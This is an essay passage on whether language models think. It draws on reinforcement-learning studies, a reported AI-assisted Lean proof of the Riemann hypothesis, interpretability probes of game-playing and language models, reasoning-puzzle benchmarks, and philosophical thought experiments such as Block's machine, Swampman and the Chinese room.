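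Patel's argument was stronger when he cited the models that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argued that these models had surely learned to pursue the goal of solving problems. Sutton conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but distinguished mathematics from the physical world, where the consequences of acting have to be learned. His objection therefore applies fully to pretraining but much less to reinforcement learning with a reliable checker. It remains strong for most subjects, because they have no such checker.

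One could also start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but he expects language models to run out of text and be replaced by systems that learn from experience, in another instance of the bitter lesson. His prediction is about researchers and data, and it could be right even if pretraining is an excellent start for a learner.

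Patel (2025) later argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous, because a model that predicts one token and gets a score for it is doing reinforcement learning in very short episodes. This seems to miss Sutton's concern that a learner's actions should affect what it sees next. In pretraining, the text continues the same way whatever the model guesses.

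Patel also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were necessary for industrial societies to reach something better. I find this comparison more persuasive, because the arithmetic of the 16 solutions shows why a learner might need text at first but doesn't imply that it will always need more of it.

### People learn from a record too

Sutton and Patel also disagreed sharply about children. Patel thinks they begin by imitating adults, but Sutton says infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy. He regards school as an exception that theories of learning should ignore, since squirrels learn about the world without it.

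Patel replied by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans succeed mainly by inheriting skills that no individual could have worked out. One example in Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. People who only boil the root may poison themselves slowly over years, but the extra steps look unnecessary because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness.

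A learner that relied on its own rewards would drop the extra steps in preparing manioc, because they take hours and seem to achieve nothing. It does better to copy its elders without understanding why. Their practice was shaped by its results, since families who prepared manioc badly became ill. Human text likewise contains some ground truth that a model can learn second-hand. Most recipes, repair manuals and proofs survive partly because they worked, although the comet example shows that false claims can survive too.

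Sutton said that he agreed with Henrich's account but thought imitation was "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave many tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, including learning a solution from someone else, the children got 74% right and the chimpanzees 36%. These results support Henrich's account of what makes humans different. They are also consistent with Sutton's view that much of the foundation is shared, though chimpanzees never developed manioc processing or semiconductors from it.

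If people become capable thinkers by absorbing a culture, a machine's dependence on human text counts less against it. But *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Gopnik has said that asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether a library is. On this view, culture needs both imitation and innovation, and the models supply only imitation.

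Gopnik tested this with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in 2023. One task was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most texts associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot is the useful object because it has a round base. On problems like this, children chose the useful object about 85% of the time, adults about 95% and GPT-4 about 76%. The gap was real but modest, and models have since learned to work out the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by experiment, which a library can't do. The comparison to a library fits pretraining fairly well, but it fits much less well when a model has also practised on thousands of problems.

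### Does practice add abilities or only reliability?

In January 2025, DeepSeek published an experiment that came close to isolating the second stage. It applied reinforcement learning to V3 straight after pretraining, without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Its solutions grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and went back to try something else. It also mixed languages, which made its solutions hard to read. The reinforcement learning took about 4% as much computing time as pretraining.

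Zichen Liu and colleagues found that V3 already paused and corrected itself in some solutions before any reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the common conclusion that reasoning had emerged from reward alone. V3's behavior isn't surprising, since people also pause and correct themselves in the text it learned from. R1-Zero shows that nobody has to prepare demonstrations of reasoning for reinforcement learning, but the pretraining text already contained a vast number of them.

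Yang Yue and colleagues asked in April 2025 whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more often. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model's score therefore depends on how many attempts it gets.

| | Problem A, chance per try | Problem B, chance per try | Average score, 1 try | Average score, 256 tries |
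| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model over four times as likely to succeed on its first attempt. But the model has also stopped trying the approach that occasionally solved problem B, so the untrained version solves more problems when given 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. In one comparison, two versions of a model each had 1,024 attempts at each of thirty AIME problems. The version without reinforcement learning solved every problem the other did, plus four more. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, however, did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

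A model can pass this test by luck, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one with correct reasoning for most of these problems. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, the version trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

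Other researchers trained for longer or controlled more carefully what the model had already learned. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a wide mix of problems, and their model solved some puzzles that the original never solved. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model what some made-up functions do to a string of letters, then rewarded it for working out the result of two functions applied in a row. It got better at chains of three or more, which were not in its training. So reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of old skills, at least when the training tasks require combining skills.

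The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less on long tasks. On a proof with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in 37% of attempts. Both models are capable of every individual step, but in practice only the more reliable one can prove the theorem.

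### Models that stop reading at a certain year

Training a model only on historical text is another way to separate what it can work out from what it has read. In December 2025 Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of models each trained from scratch on text from before a cutoff year between 1913 and 1946. The 1913 version's training text contains nothing about the First World War. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford later trained a larger model, talkie, on English text published before 1931, and showed it short example programs in Python, a language released in 1991. Talkie could write only very simple programs, but when given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

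That result goes slightly beyond the record, and it cannot have entered the training data by accident. Other results of this kind need more care, because a scan of a book from 1890 may include an introduction written in 1950.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder version, training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Many of the necessary ideas and observations were available by 1911. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from inside a small closed room. Mathematicians had worked out how to calculate in curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was drifting by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain, so the system could check its answer against that figure.

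A pass would be strong evidence against the view that these models only repackage what they have read. It would also count against Sutton's claim that they learn what people say and not how the world works. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model limited to text from before 1911 might fail just from having too little text to become competent at anything. Each Ranke model trained on 80 billion tokens, about 1/185 of what V3 had. The examiners would also have to avoid giving hints. Einstein had to decide for himself that gravity was the problem to work on and that curved space might be the answer, and a prompt could easily give away either.

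### The Riemann hypothesis

There has already been a test in mathematics where the answer was missing from the written record. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error there is at most about 550, and a similar limit applies however far you count.

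In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, also reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. It came in November, from Claude and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

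1. Arithmetic puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, throughout very long stretches of the number line.
2. A zero to the right of the "critical line" would eventually push such a sum over the limit, so no zero lies there.
3. The relevant zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so none lies to the left of it either.

Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, roughly describes who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right counterpart of that setting for the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. For example, it suggested linking a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain's length grows as the square root of the range of numbers under study, so a range of a million needs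 about a thousand links. Alpöge presented this as an idea that would astonish other mathematicians, and admitted to having little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof later used.

Alpöge's guidance may have been essential. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude, when asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, failed but found a new partial result about the zeta function. More computing power or a better model could also explain the later success. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert work using Claude with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) doesn't know how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill with AI and how much reflects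 access to better models and more computing power, and nobody outside Anthropic seems able to tell.

The proof is new, but the two also drew heavily on the existing mathematical record. The proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline also begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, six weeks before the proof was complete. One number theorist told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. No single person has mastered all of that, and a model that has read nearly everything is unusually well placed to connect the parts of that work.

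The third contributor was Lean, a language and proof checker that people built by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that someone, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A very small one looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
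  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line is the statement that adding two whole numbers gives the same result in either order. The second line uses a fact already in Lean. The checker confirms that this fact has exactly the required form. If the first line were a + b = a instead, the checker would reject the proof.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of this and no readable paper. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written the formal statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, proves exactly that statement, and is accepted by several independently written checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard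 axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

A checker like this supplies the ground truth that Sutton finds missing from language models, because its result doesn't depend on what any mathematician would say. It is also a symbolic system of the kind Newell and Simon had in mind, since people wrote all its rules of inference. Claude and Alpöge had to supply the ideas and judge which theorems mattered, because the checker does neither.

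### Steaming mugs and neon signs

Sutton could accept all of this and repeat that mathematics is a special case. Williams similarly suggests that whatever ability solved the problem may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

Four days after the proof, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, described a test of 544 questions that people find easy, and made about a fifth of them public. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They built the questions in families of four, each starting from a question they chose because it was simple and relatable, and because it would be surprising if a leading model got it wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models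 had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

Part of this fall is expected because errors compound. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. People make mistakes too, so the fall alone isn't evidence of a deep defect. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

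One explanation is that people write very little about such things. Mathematicians write down their proofs because other mathematicians can't see them otherwise, but hardly anyone writes down which mugs are steaming, because everyone in the room can see. People get this kind of perception from evolution and years of looking, and culture builds on it. Language models acquired the cultural part first. This can't be the full explanation, because today's models also train on pictures. But it fits Sutton's remark that language is a thin layer over what we share with other animals, though he seems to be wrong about how much a machine can do with that layer alone.

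### A learner with no culture

General learning combined with human culture has now produced new results, at least in mathematics, with an expert directing the work and a reliable way to check the results. But every system that has done something comparable was first trained on a vast amount of human text. Even R1-Zero, sometimes described as having learned to reason from scratch, started from V3, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens. We therefore can't tell from these successes what the same learning rules would achieve without human text.

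A small experiment suggests a way to find out how much language models owe to human text. In 2024 Gabriel Poesia, David Broman, Nick Haber and Noah Goodman gave a network with random weights only a formal checker and the axioms of a subject, such as arithmetic or group theory. The network proposed its own conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned to propose ones that were hard but not impossible for it to prove. Over time it got better at this and at proving textbook theorems it had never seen, though these were elementary and much simpler than research topics such as theta lifts.

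Nobody has tried training a system without human text using the computing power of a leading language model. There are good commercial reasons not to, since text is cheap and supplies so much that the system would otherwise have to discover. It's also unclear what a fair trial would be. No human has ever worked out number theory alone from scratch. A person who grew up without any culture would know nothing about primes, and probably wouldn't have the words to wonder about them. Humanity did start without a written record, but it needed a great many people, learning from one another over hundreds of thousands of years. A fair trial may therefore need a large population of learners that can teach one another and pass on what they find.

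## When does learned skill count as thinking?

In Turing's test, which he called the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether interrogators are wrong as often as before. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

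Typing hides the voice and body, which Turing considered irrelevant. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Either Turing slipped, or he wanted to show how a machine might imitate a person.

Machines now do better than Turing predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute imitation games in which they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person. Interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time.

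Turing accepted that a machine might fail his test because it thinks very differently from a person, so failing proves little about whether it thinks. How much passing proves depends on whether something could converse well enough to pass without thinking.

### A machine with every reply stored

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers first list every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next sentence from it. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every reply. He compared it to someone who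 plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

Such a machine would be impossibly large. If each message has 100 characters, all letters or spaces, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10¹⁴³. To cover a single exchange, the table needs an entry for each one, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A good second reply depends on both of the interrogator's messages, so the second exchange needs about 10²⁸⁶ entries.

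Most of those messages are gibberish. Block also used a smaller number, which he called arbitrary, of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. A large data centre could store one reply to each sentence, but covering two exchanges would take 10³⁰ replies. He estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies, then his machine is intelligent, which he thought absurd. The argument works against the definition, but it does much less to weaken good conversation as evidence of intelligence in machines that people could actually build. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes this point in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015), which concludes that no memorising machine could pass Turing's test.

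*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so its inner workings are irrelevant. That seems hard to maintain for an interrogator who sees only the typed replies, since Block stipulates that they are as sensible as a person's. How a system produces its behaviour therefore matters. Block didn't think this ruled out intelligent machines. He wrote that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

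A learner with limited memory can't work like Block's machine. It has to compress, finding regularities that let it produce many answers from a small store. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. A child who learns the 100 sums of single digits and a procedure for carrying can add numbers of any length.

Compression alone isn't thought. A program can shrink a novel's file without thinking about the plot, and the one-weight learner compresses a whole list of conversions into one number. Block also imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. It stores no replies, but Block thought it would be doing physics even when you would have been doing philosophy. Someone could answer that if your thoughts consist of what your brain does, the calculation reproduces them too.

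By the working definition, thinking also requires internal representations that a system combines into new conclusions or plans. Compression makes such representations more likely, because a good way to predict many different outcomes is to represent whatever produces them. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it forms and combines representations in this way.

### Boards inside a network

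Othello is a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8×8 board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", and the training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

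To rule out memorising, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on the full range of games, it still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's internal values. The best probe classified each square as black, white or empty and was wrong on 1.7% of them. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when used on a network with random weights. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found similar internal representations of the board in seven language models trained on Othello.

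*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a bird that listens to your board game from outside the window and calls out legal moves. You then discover that it has laid out two kinds of seed in the exact pattern of your board. The seeds might only be decoration. To find out, you could swap one seed for the other kind and see whether the bird's next call fits the altered pattern. Li and colleagues did the equivalent by changing the network's internal values so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's moves changed to suit the new board.

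The network's representation of the board may be less complete than this suggests. Vafa and colleagues, whose orbit-predicting network missed Newton's law of gravitation, also retrained Othello networks on small made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, whereas a network that relied on its representation of the board should have told them apart. The networks' original training had required them to distinguish positions only by which next moves were allowed.

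Planning requires more than keeping track of a board. Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for planning in Leela, a chess program in the style of AlphaZero. They studied its network without the hand-written search procedure, so the network must have learned any looking ahead it did. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that, on puzzles chosen because they are hard to solve without thinking ahead, a probe could read the best move two turns later from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy. Disturbing those values for the square where the later move would land had an unusually large effect on the network's current move.

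Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play. However, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), preferences that the network learned in training can override its look-ahead when it selects a move.

### State capitals and rhymes

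Large language models are harder to examine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of part of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced an answer, then altered those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

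When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The question never mentions Texas, so the model had represented something missing from the input and combined it with the idea of a capital. That meets the working definition of thinking, though only for a single short step. A more direct association between Dallas and Austin also helped produce the original answer.

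The model's arithmetic uses a small version of the lookup table in Block's machine. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses a stored fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they give 95. The feature for that stored fact also helps to predict the year a journal volume was published, so the model reuses the same table for different tasks. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. So a model's account of its own thinking isn't reliable evidence of how it thinks.

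Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that a language model plans its rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of this line, before the model had written any of the next. The model then wrote a second line ending with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When they inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

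"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned words in only about half the poems studied, and its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts tried. Its published examples come from the successes. The results show that one model sometimes plans, but not how often.

Later tests on models that anyone can download found less evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes what comes before it. They gave models of the Qwen-3 family sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, and it did worse on such sentences when the researchers switched off its features for the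 planned word. The smallest models always chose "a". In couplets, models often settled on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom used it to shape the words leading up to it.

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a successful probe doesn't establish that a model is planning. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal values at the line break. They then replaced those values with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the others almost never did. The others evidently used the earlier word they had to rhyme with only when producing the rhyme. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, is more than twice Gemma's size, so size alone doesn't produce this kind of planning.

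### The Tower of Hanoi

Reasoning models can also write out long chains of steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested several of these models on puzzles that could be made larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 and ten take 1,023.

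The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities, though they acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow range of reasoning.

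Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper largely written by Claude. Lawsen pointed out that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of another puzzle, which involves ferrying pairs of people across a river. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Lawsen also argued that the models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi to avoid writing out thousands of moves. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, they did very well on 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

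The objection about the river-crossing puzzle was right. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could ferry 100 pairs across when the boat was big enough. The objection about answer length explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, because the model still began to fail at around eight disks when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

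As in a long proof, small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of completing the 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reduced the error rate by asking for one move at a time and repeating the question until one answer was several votes ahead. If errors are independent and the winning answer must lead by four votes, the error rate per move falls from 1% to about one in 100 million. They solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. But they supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

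Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time, so taking more votes didn't correct them. When the model had to work out the next eight moves before committing to one, it often detected the error. This raised the largest puzzle it could solve from 11 checkers a side to 13.

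Apple had also reported that models fixate on early mistakes. In August, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that need step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models. But the ordinary models recovered more often on one test of logical reading.

The puzzles mostly measure how reliably a system can follow a long procedure, which is a poor test of thinking. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, but a ten-line program can do it without thinking. The newest model in these puzzle tests, GPT-5.2, is also much less capable than today's best models. In mathematics, models have since produced far longer arguments than any of these solutions, with a proof checker to catch their mistakes.

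### Does a thinker need a past?

Everything so far concerns what a system does now. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that its history matters too. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words of the song have a meaning, but the meaning plays no part in breaking the glass. Dretske wanted to know how the meaning of a state in the brain could do any better. His answer was learning, which works like this in a bird:

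1. Some state in a jay's brain becomes active whenever it sees orange and black wings. This state indicates monarch butterflies, but it doesn't yet control what the jay does about them.
2. The jay eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits.
3. Learning changes the jay's brain so that the same state now makes it turn away.

The state acquired its new role because of what it indicates, so what it indicates helps explain why the jay turns away. The state also now has a function it can fail to perform, as when the jay avoids a harmless butterfly with similar wings. Dretske thought instincts were different. A moth dives when it hears a bat because of what happened to its ancestors, not because of anything it has learned.

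On this view, training counts in a network's favour. Gradient descent adjusted the Othello network's weights because states that matched the board led to better predictions, much as vomiting changed the jay. A hand-written rule in Cyc, by contrast, gets its meaning from the people who entered it.

In 1987, Donald Davidson used a story to test whether having thoughts depends on a creature's history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman couldn't recognise those friends, because it had never met them, and that its words didn't mean anything. He concluded that it had no thoughts, and Dretske accepted that conclusion.

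Many people find this hard to believe. If asked for 17 × 6, Swampman will answer 102, and its brain will go through the same steps as Davidson's would have. If it gets lost, it can work out a route home. Its lack of a past seems a good reason to doubt that it is thinking about Davidson's friends in particular, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it is working anything out. Dretske would reply that without meaning there is nothing to work out, only one brain state causing another. The disagreement is therefore about the word "representations" in the working definition, and whether a state can represent something by its present role alone.

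Cases of amnesia can show what happens when learning stops. In 1953, when Henry Molaison was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, from both sides of his brain. He could barely form lasting memories of facts or events for the rest of his life, but his IQ after the operation was 112, slightly higher than before.

The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked Henry Molaison, an amnesic patient who could not form lasting memories of new events, to remember the number 584. Fifteen minutes later he could still recall it, and he explained how. The digits add up to 17, so he remembered the 8, subtracted it from 17 to get 9, and split that into 5 and 4. Soon afterwards he had forgotten both the number and the conversation. He was plainly thinking, and he used reasoning to keep hold of a number he would otherwise have forgotten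 sooner.

| | Learned in the past | Can still learn lastingly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most people | yes | yes |
| Molaison after surgery | yes | barely |
| A language model with fixed weights | yes | no |
| Swampman on arrival | no | yes |
| Block's machine | no | no |

Molaison's case shows that a person can think while learning almost nothing that lasts, so fixed weights don't by themselves prevent a language model from thinking. But he had to hold the 17 in mind while he subtracted 8, so thinking seems to need some short-lived change. He also kept some ability to learn: he got better at tracing shapes in a mirror with practice, though he didn't remember practising. And he had learned normally for 27 years, so his case can't show that thinking is possible without earlier learning.

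Only Swampman, an imagined duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, tests whether thought requires learning, and nothing like him will ever appear. Karpathy's tiny model of first names has 4,192 weights. If each weight only needed the correct sign, random guessing would get them all right about once in 10¹²⁶² tries. Many other settings would work as well, but nobody could find one by chance. So learning may not be necessary for thought in principle, but without it, evolution or a designer has to do what learning would have done.

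### The Chinese room

John Searle's best-known argument applies to learned programs as well as hand-written ones. In 1980 Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for matching and copying Chinese symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He still believed that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine.

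A trained network is also a program, made of multiplications and additions that Searle could do by hand. For a model with 100 billion weights, at one operation a second, each token would take him about 6,000 years. He could also do the training by hand, and would understand no more Chinese at the end. So if his argument is sound, it applies whether a programmer wrote the rules or gradient descent found them.

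The main reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. The understanding might belong to Searle, the book and his notes together, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he was the entire system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, although he would have no access to what it understands.

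I think the reply blocks Searle's conclusion, because what is true of the man needn't be true of the whole. It doesn't prove that the whole understands. Whether it does may depend on what is in the book. If the book simply lists answers, the room is Block's machine. If following the book means building a model of what the questions are about and drawing conclusions from it, the room is much closer to a person. Searle's story doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of book.

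The working definition of thinking concerns what a system's representations do, so a system can meet it without our knowing whether it is conscious, meaning whether there is something it is like to be that system. Thinking and experience sometimes occur separately. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they can't see, and an animal may feel pain without drawing any conclusion from it. So finding "Texas" inside a language model is evidence that it reasons about Texas, but doesn't show whether the model feels anything.
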